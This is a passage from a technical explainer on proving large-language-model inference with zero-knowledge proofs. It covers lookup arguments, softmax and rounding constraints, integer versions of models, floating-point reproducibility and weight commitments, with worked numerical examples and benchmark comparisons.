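A sumcheck can't add up the fractions directly, because 1/(X − a) isn't a polynomial in a. In the basic version of LogUp, the prover commits to a helper value h for each fraction and proves that h · (X − a) = 1. That is a lot of additional data to commit to. Papini and Haböck (2023), in *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR*, remove the helper values by never carrying out the division. They store each fraction as a pair of numerator and denominator and add pairs by the school rule:

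(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd).

At X = 10, the three lookups in the example are (1, 8), (1, 8) and (1, 5). The table entries, with their signs reversed, are (0, 9), (−2, 8) and (−1, 5). Adding neighbours gives

(1, 8) + (1, 8) = (16, 64),

(1, 5) + (0, 9) = (9, 45),

(−2, 8) + (−1, 5) = (−18, 40).

The first two results add up to (1296, 2880), and adding the third gives (0, 115200). The verifier checks that the last numerator is zero and the last denominator is nonzero. Without the second check, a prover could pass by making the final pair (0, 0).

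These additions form a binary tree, which is a layered circuit with regular wiring, so GKR can check it from the root to the leaves. The leaves contain only the lookups, the table and the multiplicities. Besides the looked-up values, the prover commits only to the multiplicities. For 2³⁰ fractions, the tree adds at most 1,365/|F| to the soundness error.

This requires more arithmetic from the prover. Papini and Haböck count about 43 multiplications per lookup, compared with 19 for the basic version. But committing to a value with elliptic curves takes the equivalent of several hundred multiplications, so they expected the prover to be at least ten times faster with those commitments. With Reed-Solomon commitments, they expected it to be two to ten times faster. Both figures are forecasts from operation counts, not measurements.

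All these methods go through the whole table at least once per proof. ZKTorch often needs tables much larger than the list of lookups, so Chen and colleagues chose cq, a lookup argument that also uses sums of fractions but whose proving time doesn't depend on the size of the table.

### Softmax step by step

Proving softmax uses all of these tools. For example, a row with the scores 4.0, 2.5 and 0.7 can be stored as the integers 40, 25 and 7, with the outputs as integers out of 1,000.

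**Subtracting the maximum.** Subtracting the same number from every score leaves softmax unchanged. Subtracting the maximum turns the scores into 0, −15 and −33, so every exponential lies between 0 and 1 and the table needs no positive inputs. The prover supplies the maximum as advice. It can justify this value by showing that no score is larger and that the product of all the differences is zero, which means at least one score equals it. The check matters because the exponentials are rounded. If the prover could supply 90 instead of 40, they would round to 7, 2 and 0, and the weights would be 778, 222 and 0 instead of 794, 177 and 29.

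**Splitting the exponent.** An exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so one large table can become several small ones. For −33,

exp(−3.3) = exp(−3) · exp(−0.3) ≈ 0.050 · 0.741 ≈ 0.037.

Two tables of ten entries each replace one table of a hundred. For a 32-bit exponent, four tables of 256 entries each replace one with more than four billion. A third decimal digit would hardly need a table, because exp(−10) rounds to zero at this precision.

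zkLLM, a system from 2024 for models with up to 13 billion weights, takes this approach. Peng and colleagues describe its two main parts: tlookup, a lookup argument for non-linear operations on whole tensors, and zkAttn, a protocol for attention and its softmax. tlookup uses the same sums of fractions as LogUp, and zkAttn splits the exponent into digits and sends each digit to its own table.

**Proving the normaliser.** The three exponentials are 1000, 223 and 37, with the sum 1260. In zkGPT, the prover supplies each weight as advice and proves the division with a range check. For the second weight, 1000 · 223/1260 ≈ 176.98, so the correct value is 177:

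1260 · 353 ≤ 2 · 1000 · 223 < 1260 · 355,

or 444,780 ≤ 446,000 < 447,300. With 178, the left side would be 447,300 and the check would fail.

zkAttn avoids the division. Instead of the maximum, it subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, so that the new exponentials already add up to about one. In the example this logarithm is 4.23, which rounds to 4.2. The prover supplies the 4.2, and the proof checks that the row adds up to 1,000 within a tolerance. It adds up to about 1,032. With 4.3 the sum would be 933, and with 4.1 it would be 1,140, so a tolerance of 50 leaves only one choice. A tolerance of 100 would let the prover choose between two slightly different results. Solberg points out that neither zkLLM nor zkGPT fixes the exact integer behaviour of the model that the server runs.

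### Constraint fusion

A range check accompanies every rounding step, and in zkGPT these checks take more time than anything else. Qu and colleagues therefore merge neighbouring steps and round once at the end. In attention, the softmax weights multiply a list of values, say 10, 20 and 30. Done separately, the prover rounds three weights and then rounds the result, (794·10 + 177·20 + 29·30)/1000 = 12.35. The fused version goes directly to

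(1000·10 + 223·20 + 37·30)/1260 ≈ 12.36,

with a single range check for the final 12.

Fusion reduces the number of rounding steps in an attention layer from (3/2)·h·s(s + 1) + sd to (1/2)·h·s(s + 1) + sd, where h is the number of attention heads, s the number of tokens and d the model width. For GPT-2, which has 12 heads and a width of 768, the count falls by 29%, from 43,584 to 30,912, at the 32 tokens used in the zkGPT experiments. By the same formula, the reduction would be 64% at 1,024 tokens, because the terms quadratic in s then dominate. Fusion also removes about half of the rounding steps in GELU and normalisation.

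Some steps can't be merged. An exponential table needs an integer input, so the rounding before it has to stay. Merging the maximum with the exponential would make the whole row the table's input, and a row of 32 numbers with 16 bits each has 2⁵¹² possible values.

Fusion reduced the time for lookups from 22.4 to 12.1 seconds and the total proving time from 33.2 to 21.8 seconds, so lookups still take more than half of the total. Fusion also produces larger numbers. In the fused calculation of a standard deviation for GPT-2, values could reach about 2⁵⁹, which fits easily into zkGPT's field of roughly 2²⁵⁴ elements but not into *Sable*'s.

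The range checks may need tables with more than 2³² entries. zkGPT uses Lasso, a lookup argument that splits a regular table into c smaller ones. For m lookups in a table of n entries, the prover mainly has to commit to 3cm + c·n^(1/c) values. With a million lookups, n = 2³² and c = 2, that is about 6.1 million values instead of more than four billion.

### Jolt Atlas

In the systems above, lookups fill the gaps that polynomials leave. Jolt Atlas, which Benno and colleagues published in February 2026, starts from lookups and uses them for as many operations as it can. It inherits a different kind of lookup argument from Jolt. The prover represents each lookup by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the chosen position and zeros elsewhere. To look up position 2 in the table 0, 1, 2, 6, counting from zero, it uses (0, 0, 1, 0), and the result is

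0·0 + 0·1 + 1·2 + 0·6 = 2.

This is a sum of products, so a sumcheck can prove it for all lookups together. Two more sumchecks show that every entry is 0 or 1 and that the entries add up to 1. Without these checks, the prover could use (0, 4, 0, 0) and get the result 4, which isn't in the table.

A 64-bit input would need a vector with 2⁶⁴ entries. Jolt Atlas splits the input into eight 8-bit pieces, each with its own 256-entry vector, and multiplies the vectors together. The table would also be too large to write out, so it needs a structure that makes this unnecessary. According to a16z crypto's *Instruction execution*, part of the Jolt documentation, the verifier must be able to evaluate the table's multilinear extension quickly, and each entry must be computable from separate calculations on the first and second parts of its index.

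ReLU meets both conditions. Write an 8-bit number as a high half H and a low half L, and let b be the sign bit, which is part of H. Then

ReLU = (1 − b) · H · 16 + (1 − b) · L.

For 37, or 0010 0101 in binary, H is 2, L is 5 and b is 0, so the result is 32 + 5 = 37. For any negative number, b is 1 and the result is 0. Each term is a factor from the high half times a factor from the low half. The same formula works for longer numbers.

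The functions tanh and erf, which GELU uses, have no such formula, so Jolt Atlas needs actual tables for them. To limit these to 2¹⁶ entries, it divides the inputs by 4. TeleSparse, where the idea comes from, adjusts the following weights to compensate, but Jolt Atlas doesn't, because it would have to commit to new weights. The division hardly affects the results for large inputs, since tanh(10) and tanh(2.5) are both close to 1. It changes them considerably for small inputs, since tanh(0.4) is 0.38 and tanh(0.1) is 0.10. Benno and colleagues found differences of up to 55 on a scale of 128, or 43% of the function's maximum. They call this acceptable for most inference tasks but give no accuracy results on standard tasks to support the claim.

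The benchmarks ran on a MacBook Pro with an M3 chip and 16 GB of memory. A proof for nanoGPT with a quarter of a million weights took 14 seconds, compared with 237 seconds for EZKL. The 17-fold speedup is approximate because the EZKL figure comes from a published benchmark, not from the same laptop. Generating the keys took half a second, compared with more than 400 seconds for EZKL, but verification was slower, at 0.52 seconds compared with 0.34. A proof for GPT-2 with 125 million weights took 38 seconds, including about 16 for sumchecks, 7.5 for computing the witness and 3.5 for commitments.

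a16z crypto's *Understanding Jolt* explains that lookups help with instructions that have no small circuit but can be worse for those that do. In Jolt, lookups for executing instructions take about 20% of the proving time and ordinary constraints about 40%.

*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also breaks models into reusable operators, including representative non-linear functions, but gives each its own proof protocol and combines the proofs into one for the whole model. A new architecture then needs a new arrangement of operators rather than a new proof system, much as with ZKTorch's basic blocks. Yang and colleagues report smaller proofs and faster verification than earlier systems. They describe OpenLLM's efficiency as competitive with the best interactive protocols, which, unlike OpenLLM, require the prover and verifier to exchange messages.

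### Whether simpler functions are cheaper to look up

*A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML* (Jo, 2026) argues that the largest part of the work of proving an activation function is no smaller for a simple function than for a complicated one.

The argument assumes one-hot lookups like those in Jolt Atlas. For each lookup, the prover works with the vectors that mark the chosen position. This work depends on the number of lookups, the positions they select and the number of bits in a position, but not on the values in the table. In the example above, replacing the table 0, 1, 2, 6 with 0, 1, 4, 9 would change the result but not the number of operations. A function's symmetry or low degree therefore can't reduce the work for a single lookup. Such structure can reduce only the work on the table itself, which the prover does once per proof.

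This second overhead must stay small for the conclusion to matter in practice, and it would grow if deeper models needed ever more precise tables. Jo argues that they don't, at least for transformers that normalise the values before each attention or feed-forward step. In such a network, the only data-dependent amplification of a layer's rounding errors comes from the normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation σ. If σ stays above some minimum, the same precision is enough for every layer, and the resources needed for a proof grow almost in proportion to the number of layers. Jo measured how they grow with depth on both EZKL and Jolt Atlas.

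The minimum for σ is an assumption about typical inputs, and whether it holds depends on the network. An unusual prompt could violate it. The proof would still be sound, but the integer model's output might differ more from the original model's.

Under this principle, the only way to reduce the work per lookup is to use fewer bits for the position. Jo did this without changing any output. The change reduced proving time and is now part of the underlying software. The effect depends on the lookup argument. *NanoZK* (2026) uses Plookup, where a lookup takes one constraint whether the table has 8-bit or 16-bit inputs. It therefore uses 16-bit tables for better accuracy, though they have 256 times as many entries as 8-bit tables.

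Jo's result also doesn't cover methods that avoid lookups, such as SafetyNets' squaring, which needs none, and constraint fusion, which removes many of them by using the form of the calculation. Although the table is a secondary source of overhead, its structure can determine whether a lookup is possible at all. Jolt Atlas can look up ReLU for inputs so long that the full table would be far too large to store, but it has to shorten the inputs before looking up tanh.

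## Rounding, integer ranges and exact reproduction

Most proof systems prove inference for an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point inference isn't one exactly defined function. The prover has to keep every number within the range of the field. The integer version also sometimes gives a different output from the original.

### Why floating-point results vary

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so most additions round. BF16, a 16-bit format used to publish many language models, has eight significant bits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, so the result depends on the order of the additions. GPUs usually accumulate sums in 32 bits, where the same thing happens from about 16.8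 million upwards.

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, which a GPU adds in parallel groups. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) examined what determines the grouping by running the same prompts through vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used inference programs. Repeated runs agreed in every bit when the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. Changing the batch size often changed the results, because the software picks different routines for different matrix shapes. The text of the other requests in the batch never affected them. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for GPU computing, changed the internal values of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model by 1 to 5%.

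Truly random results were rare. They came from atomic additions, in which parallel threads add to the same memory cell in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found atomic additions only in certain routines for models with integer-quantized weights.

Small rounding differences can change an entire reply. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can reverse their order. The model then reads the new token as part of its input, so every later token may change too. Since a client can't control the batch size, which can cause these differences, two honest runs of the same prompt can produce different text.

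### An integer version of the model

Quantization stores numbers as small integers with a shared scale. Providers already use it to save memory and time, but they usually keep some steps, such as softmax, in floating point. An integer model has no floating-point steps. Integer sums don't depend on the order of the terms, so a GPU can add them in parallel without changing the result.

In *Sable*, the activations that pass from layer to layer are 24-bit integers. Before each matrix product, the model divides every row by a power of two, rounds the results to integers from −127 to 127, and records that power of two as the row's scale. For the row 1000, −37, 412, dividing by 4 would leave 250, which is too large, so the model divides by 8 and gets 125, −5 and 52. The proof has to show that 8 is the smallest power of two that brings the row into range. Otherwise the prover could divide by 16,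 get 63, −2 and 26, and run a less precise model than the one it promised.

Each output column of the weights has a single power-of-two scale. Since the scale doesn't change within a sum, the model adds the integer products exactly and rounds only the total.

One unusually large activation would force a large scale on its whole row, and that scale would round the small values to zero. Solberg therefore multiplies the activations by a fixed random rotation, which spreads outliers over many coordinates. It adjusts the weights to compensate, so the rotated model computes the same function as the original apart from rounding. A calibration run on 1,024 tokens of technical text then sets the scales that must stay fixed across inputs.

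### Wraparound

The verifier checks equations modulo p, but the integer model is defined over the integers. If an integer reaches p, it wraps around, and an equation that is false over the integers can hold modulo p. For example, 12 · 9 = 11 holds modulo 97, although the integer product is 108.

*Sable* works modulo the prime 2,130,706,433, slightly less than 2³¹. A product of two 8-bit values is at most 127² = 16,129, so a sum of 2¹⁵ such products can reach 528,515,072, just below 2²⁹. In softmax, each exponential is an integer up to 2¹⁰, so the denominator for a context of 2²⁰ tokens can reach 2³⁰, about half the modulus. Either maximum would wrap around if multiplied by 8.

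Rounding is where this matters most. To divide a total t by 2ᵏ and round, the prover supplies the result c, and a lookup checks that

0 ≤ t + 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2ᵏc < 2ᵏ.

For t = 13 and k = 2, the correct result is 3, and 13 + 2 − 4·3 = 3 is in range. But modulo 97, c = 28 also passes, because 15 − 4·28 = −97 ≡ 0, and so do 52 and 76. A second range check, on c, excludes them. If c must lie between −12 and 12, then 15 − 4c lies between −33 and 63. No two integers in that range are equal modulo 97, so only the correct result passes.

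*Sable* applies this reasoning to every equation. Range checks limit each variable, and Solberg uses these limits to show that the two sides of an equation always differ by less than p. The only multiple of p that small is zero, so the equation holds modulo p exactly when it holds over the integers. Solberg also proves that each step has only one output that satisfies its equations, so values that pass all the checks are the values the integer model computes.

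Some sums and products are too large for the field, so *Sable* computes them in pieces. Attention multiplies the exponentials by 8-bit values and adds the results, and over 2²⁰ tokens this sum could reach about 2³⁷. *Sable* instead sums blocks of 4,096 tokens, which keeps each sum below 2²⁹, and rounds each block's sum before combining them. To draw a random token, it multiplies a 30-bit random number by the sum of all the token probabilities. The result can be 60 bits long, and the proof checks it ten bits at a time, as in long multiplication.

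It is easy to overlook a bound. To normalise a row, the model writes the sum of its squares as a 16-bit number times a power of two. For the sum 130,050, the correct form is 32,512 · 2² with a remainder of 2. However,

130,050 · 2¹⁴ = p + 32,767,

so without a further check the prover could claim the form 32,767 · 2⁻¹⁴, which is only about 2. The normalised row would then effectively be 255 times too large. *Sable* prevents this by allowing a sum to be scaled up only if it is below 2¹⁶.

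During development, *Sable* had a similar gap. In some places the model multiplies a total by a power of two instead of dividing, and the checks bounded the result of this multiplication but not its input. A randomised search found false values that could have passed the checks. Solberg added the missing bound, and the test suite now confirms that the verifier rejects these forgeries. Such multiplications couldn't be banned because they are needed to process ordinary text. In a sample of Wikipedia text, they occurred in 1.7% of the rows that the affected steps processed.

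### Small and large fields

zkLLM and zkGPT work in fields with at least 2²⁵³ elements, where a single element can hold any intermediate value of a transformer. Their designers hardly have to worry about large sums. They still need the bound on a rounded result, though. In the example above, the check allows four remainders, and in any field with an odd modulus each of them corresponds to some c.

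Small fields make proving faster, because an element fits into a machine word, and they save memory. The 600 billion values that *Sable* commits to for its longest sequence take up 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each, and would take up about 19 terabytes at 32 bytes each. But the designer has to bound the values at every step, split large products and groups of lookups, and draw the challenges from an extension field. FlashProve uses a field of about 2⁶⁴ elements, in which a 60-bit product fits without being split.

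A small field also makes it harder to add precision. If *Sable* computed the softmax exponentials with 16 bits instead of 10, the sum for a block of 4,096 tokens could reach 2³⁵, and the proof would have to split every exponential into two parts.

### How much accuracy the integer model loses

Solberg compared *Sable*'s integer model with the BF16 original and two common 8-bit versions, FP8 and INT8. The 8-bit versions round weights and activations but otherwise compute in floating point. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Solberg measured it on the WikiText-2 test set, with 296,815 predictions. Agreement is the share of these predictions for which a version's most likely next token matches the original's. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems.

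| Model | Version | Perplexity | Change from BF16 | Agreement | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | BF16 | 5.151 | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | 5.186 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | INT8 | 5.231 | +1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| | *Sable* | 5.580 | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | BF16 | 7.444 | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | 7.480 | +0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
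| | INT8 | 7.572 | +1.7% | 92.4% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
| | *Sable* | 7.933 | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | 8.455 | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | FP8 | 8.484 | +0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | INT8 | 8.425 | −0.4% | 95.5% | 79.5% | 92.1% |
| | *Sable* | 8.618 | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The integer model is clearly less accurate than the other 8-bit versions, although the exam scores fall by less than two points. To find the cause on Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg made individual steps more precise. Queries and keys are the vectors whose products determine how strongly one token attends to another. Giving them 12 bits instead of 8 removed 37% of the perplexity gap and raised agreement to 88.6%. A floating-point softmax, a finer activation table and a 16-bit version of one of the feed-forward products each removed 3% or less. Making all four changes worked no better than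 using 12-bit queries and keys alone. Calibrating on WikiText-2 training text hardly helped either. Solberg hasn't found what causes the rest of the gap, but suspects the 8-bit inputs to the matrix products and the 8-bit values in attention.

*Sable* can't yet prove the version with 12-bit queries and keys. The attention scores could reach 2³⁰, but the table of exponentials has only 2²³ entries, so the prover would have to round every score before looking it up. Solberg estimates that the rounding would lengthen proving by 30 to 68%, depending on sequence length.

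For the Qwen3 models, choosing better scales improved accuracy without adding any work to the proof. Within each head, the scale of the queries times the scale of the keys has to equal one fixed number, so that every head can use the same table of exponentials. The head with the widest range of values determines this number, and in most other heads it can be divided between queries and keys in more than one way. Solberg originally made the keys' scale as coarse as this allowed, which left the keys with only about two useful bits out of eight in most layers. Choosing the division that minimises the rounding noise removed 23% of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-32B and 53% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It also raised their MMLU scores by 2.6 and 3.0 points. The table above includes this improvement.

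The remaining gap has different causes in the two models. In tests on part of WikiText-2, 12-bit queries and keys would have closed it completely for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they removed only 21% of it for Qwen3-32B. For that model, using nine bits instead of eight for the input of the last feed-forward product removed 46%. The existing equations can handle nine bits there, but this change lowered the GSM8K score in an earlier test, so Solberg didn't adopt it.

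Most of that drop on GSM8K came from a change in answer style, which doesn't show up in perplexity. Arithmetic errors may have contributed little. Qwen3-32B sometimes starts an answer in a long step-by-step style, and the integer version did so on 527 of the 1,319 problems, compared with 92 for BF16. The integer version solved 89.2% of the problems it answered in this style and 94.2% of the others.

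Perplexity also predicts the MMLU results poorly. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a much smaller perplexity gap than Qwen2.5-32B, but its MMLU score drops slightly more. Solberg attributes this to the Qwen3 models being less certain of their answers. The typical lead of the best answer over the second best is about a third smaller than in Qwen2.5, so an error of the same size changes more answers.

For some inputs, a value in the integer model would leave its permitted range. The model then has no defined output, and an honest prover has to stop. Solberg found no such inputs in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary test text or in 160 artificial sequences, such as random bytes or one token repeated 4,096 times. In an earlier version, a few rare tokens caused this problem when they came first in a prompt, and Solberg changed the definition to cover them. Someone who knows the weights might still be able to construct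 a failing prompt, which a server could then refuse to answer. If the weights are public, the client can run the integer model to check whether the refusal was justified.

### Serving the model that the proof describes

A proof about the integer model covers a reply only if that model would have produced it, so the provider has to serve the integer model. Serving it needn't be slow. Solberg's serving program generated 27.5 tokens per second for a single request to Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 25.3 in FP8 and 21.0 in BF16 for a standard serving program on the same GPU. With 32 simultaneous requests, the integer model generated text at 79% of the FP8 speed and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

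A provider that keeps serving the floating-point model can't expect its replies to pass an exact check. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test of this with FlashProve, in which researchers compared each token of 192 ordinary floating-point replies with the integer model's most likely choice. None of the replies matched at every position. The researchers only scored the replies and didn't produce full proofs for them. Nobody had substituted the model, so a mismatch in this setting isn't evidence of cheating.

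The result isn't surprising, because the two versions often disagree on single tokens. According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model picks a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the disagreements were independent and occurred at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match completely less than one time in a thousand. For *Sable*'s version of Qwen2.5-32B, with 13.7% disagreement, the chance would be less than one in a million. Random sampling adds another source of mismatches. FlashProve's proof assumes deterministic decoding, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

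FlashProve also offers a looser policy that accepts tokens other than the most likely one, within limits the user sets, so more floating-point replies can pass. But Ticong notes that passing this check doesn't show how the server produced the text, so the check's value depends on the limits.

### Proofs that allow for rounding errors

Song wants providers to keep their floating-point systems unchanged. FlashProve-Next uses rounding contracts instead of an integer model. Each contract defines the rounding that the proof will accept for one type of operation. In calibration runs on five models, covering 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and 1.96 million rows from other operations, the contracts never rejected an honest result. This is good evidence that honest servers will pass, but it doesn't show how far a dishonest server could steer a reply by choosing the most useful permitted error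 at every step.

The same difficulty arises inside the proof protocol if the prover and verifier calculate with rounded numbers. Suppose they run a sumcheck over the real numbers, and the prover claims a sum that is too large by 1. The prover can add 1/2 to its first polynomial, so that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the false total. The next claim is then too large by only 1/2, whatever the challenge is. Repeating this halves the error in each round. After ten rounds the error is below 0.001, and a verifier that tolerates errors of 0.001 accepts. In a finite field, no non-zero error is smaller than another, so the final check is exact. It fails because halving 1 ten times still gives a non-zero element.

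*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) builds on an approximate sumcheck by Bitan and colleagues to construct a version of GKR that withstands such attacks and lets both the prover and the verifier use floating-point numbers. The protocol has two error thresholds, Δ₀ < Δ, measured from the exact result that real or complex arithmetic would give without rounding. If the claimed output is within Δ₀ of that result, the honest prover always convinces the verifier. If it is off by more than Δ, any prover fails with high probability. The protocol has no guarantee for errors between the two thresholds. *Sable*, by contrast, proves the result of one particular rounding procedure.

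The protocol draws its challenges from the complex roots of unity. These lie on the circle of radius 1, so their powers neither grow nor shrink in magnitude. In ordinary GKR, the verifier merges two claims by picking a random point on a line, but that point would usually lie off the circle. Das and colleagues instead add the two claims, with a random root of unity as the coefficient. They set the tolerances by working backwards from the final check on the input, so that a large error in the output will almost certainly remain detectable at every later step.

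The guarantee depends on public bounds on the size of every value in the circuit and on the coefficients that describe the wiring. It may also require very high precision. The number of bits used in the security proof grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the circuit. Ignoring constant factors, it is about 50,000 bits for a circuit with 100 layers and 2⁴⁰ gates. This much precision is sufficient for the proof, but the protocol might work with far less.

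The circuits contain only additions and multiplications, so a language model's ReLU and softmax would need separate treatment. An approximate result also can't always determine the next token. If the proof guarantees each score only to within Δ, and the two highest scores differ by less than 2Δ, either token could be correct.

### Replaying the original computation

*VeriLLM* (2025) assumes that floating-point arithmetic and hardware differences make exact verification infeasible. Checks such as *TOPLOC* therefore accept activations that are only approximately equal. Cankaya's experiments are strong evidence against this assumption, at least for Nvidia GPUs and software without atomic additions.

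To repeat a computation exactly, an auditor needs to know the GPU model, the weights in the format the server used, how the work was divided among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the server is running, and recording it takes one number per step. If the server processes new prompts and ongoing replies in the same step, it also has to record which sequences are which and how long each one is.

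The auditor doesn't need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor by imitating how the GPU groups and truncates sums. For functions that the GPU only approximates, the program uses tables of the chip's actual outputs, including a four-gigabyte table for exponentials. On Qwen3-4B, it reproduced every value that four types of GPU computed in a feed-forward block. It also reproduced all 71 million values in an attention block with 4,000 tokens.

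Emulation is slow, but the auditor can check a random sample. If a server misreports 0.1% of its computations, checking 3,200 random sequences has a 96% chance of exposing at least one false record. Because rounding errors depend on the hardware and software, the auditor can also use them to detect a false report about either.

As with any re-execution, clients have to trust an auditor who holds the weights. The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, although several gave identical results in repeated runs on real GPUs. Kimi-K2-Thinking's results varied between runs because its software used atomic additions to process the 4-bit weights.

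Providers can also use routines whose results don't depend on the batch size. The auditor then doesn't need the batch size to reproduce the outputs, but also can't use the outputs to detect a false report of it. An early implementation reduced throughput by about 20%, but DeepSeek reports a negligible slowdown when its V4 models generate text.

If the order of every addition is known, floating-point inference is a deterministic function, and a cryptographic proof could in principle cover it directly. But floating-point rounding happens inside the matrix products, where a sumcheck can't handle it. An A100 GPU adds eight products to a running total and truncates the result before adding the next eight. *Sable*'s longest sequence takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ multiplications by weights, so it would need more than 6 × 10¹³ truncations. If each truncation took one lookup, the prover would need about 90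 times as many lookups as *Sable* uses for the integer model.

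## Committing to the weights and keeping them secret

The proof must show that the prover computed the fixed integer model correctly and used the weights committed to in C_W. After the product sumcheck, one claim remains for each weight matrix, W̃(r) = v, where r is a random point. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, r has 20 coordinates, ten from the claim about the layer's output and ten from the sumcheck challenges. The prover uses a polynomial commitment to show that v is correct without sending the weights.

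A model like Qwen2.5-32B has five large weight matrices in each of its 64 layers, so a proof produces more than 300 such claims, all at different points. Solberg multiplies each claim by a random number, adds the results and runs further sumchecks that reduce the total to a claim at one common point. The commitment scheme then has to prove only one combined value.

### Pairing-based commitments

The schemes with the shortest proofs of a value use elliptic curves with a pairing, an operation that can check a product of two numbers hidden in curve points. KZG is the best known of these. To set it up for a polynomial g in two variables, someone picks secret field elements s₁ and s₂, publishes curve points computed from them and deletes the secrets. The prover can then combine the published points into a commitment to g(s₁, s₂) without knowing either secret.

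Take the polynomial g from the first sumcheck example, with g(4, 10) = 138, or 41 modulo 97. The difference between g and this value splits into two products:

g(x₁, x₂) − 138 = (x₁ − 4)(3x₂ + 2) + (x₂ − 10) · 13.

The prover commits to the two quotients, 3x₂ + 2 and 13, and the verifier uses pairings to check the equation at the secret point. If the prover claimed 42 instead of 41, no quotients would work, because the right side is always zero at (4, 10) and the left side would not be. The scheme needs one quotient per variable, so proving one value of the polynomial for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix takes 20 curve points, or about a kilobyte.

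As with other trusted setups, anyone who kept s₁ and s₂ could prove false values. A large quantum computer could recover the secrets from the published points.

### Reed-Solomon codes and hash trees

Hash-based schemes have no secret to destroy. The prover uses the table's entries as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at twice as many points as there are entries. The table 0, 1, 2, 6 becomes f(X) = X + 2X² + 6X³. Modulo 97, eight suitable points are ±1, ±22, ±33 and ±47, which have only four distinct squares, ±1 and ±22. The encoding includes f(33) = 68 and f(−33) = 20. The encodings of two different tables agree at no more than three of the eight points.

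The prover then builds a Merkle tree by hashing the encoded values and repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. This hash, called the root, is the commitment. To open a position, the prover reveals the value there and the hashes needed to recompute the root.

BaseFold, the scheme that *Sable* uses, proves a value by repeatedly halving the table. Setting x₂ = 10 combines neighbouring entries with the weights −9 and 10, so 0 and 1 become 10, and 2 and 6 become 42. The encoded values can be folded directly. If a and b are the values at ω and −ω, and r is the challenge, then

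(a + b)/2 + r · ((a − b)/(2ω) − (a + b)/2)

is a value in the encoding of the shorter table. For ω = 33 and r = 10, this gives 44 + 10 · (36 − 44) = −36, or 61. The shorter table has the polynomial 10 + 42Y, which is also 61 at Y = 33² = 22. Folding again with x₁ = 4 leaves −3 · 10 + 4 · 42 = 138, the value of g(4, 10).

The prover also commits to the shorter encodings, and the verifier opens random positions to check that each fold follows the formula. In the real protocol, the prover must not know a challenge before it commits to the encoding that the challenge folds. The prover already knows the point (4, 10), so those coordinates can't be the challenges. BaseFold therefore runs another sumcheck, which moves the claim to a new point whose coordinates serve as the folding challenges.

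FRI, the test used in STARKs, folds in the same way to show that committed values are close to a valid Reed-Solomon encoding. Inference provers took this method of committing from STARKs, along with the small fields that make it fast. They left out the execution trace and use sumchecks for the network. Like *Sable*, FlashProve commits with Reed-Solomon codes and Merkle trees.

The verifier has to open many positions because a cheating prover might falsify only some of them. In *Sable*, checking one random position misses a false encoding with probability up to about 0.72, and checking 153 positions lowers that probability to 2⁻⁷³. The prover must also solve a hash puzzle, which takes about a billion attempts, before it learns the positions. Trying again for better positions therefore takes much more computation, which lowers the effective error to 2⁻¹⁰³.

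For 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, these openings take up 76 MiB in *Sable*, more than half of the proof. *Sable* arranges the committed values in 32,600 columns, and each of the 153 queries opens four values in every column, at four bytes per value. zkLLM commits with elliptic curves instead, and Xia and colleagues list its proofs at under 200 kilobytes.

| | Pairing-based (KZG) | Hash-based (FRI, BaseFold) |
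|---|---|---|
| Setup | Secrets that someone must destroy | No secrets |
| Evidence for one value | One curve point per variable | Many opened positions with their hashes |
| Prover's main work | Weighted sums of curve points | Encoding and hashing |
| Typical field | About 256 bits | 31 to 64 bits |
| Large quantum computer | Could prove false values | No efficient attack known |

Hash-based schemes are also faster for the prover. By Solberg's figures, zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion weights, or 76 nanoseconds per weight, while FlashProve took 2,324 seconds for 400.7 billion, or 5.8 nanoseconds per weight. Part of the difference comes from the hardware, since zkLLM ran on an A100 and FlashProve on the newer H100. A provider commits to the weights before serving any requests, so this step doesn't delay replies.

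### Binding and hiding

A commitment binds the provider to one set of weights. It can also be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about them. A plain Merkle root is binding but not hiding, because someone who suspects that a secret model is a copy of a published one can encode the published weights the same way and compare the roots.

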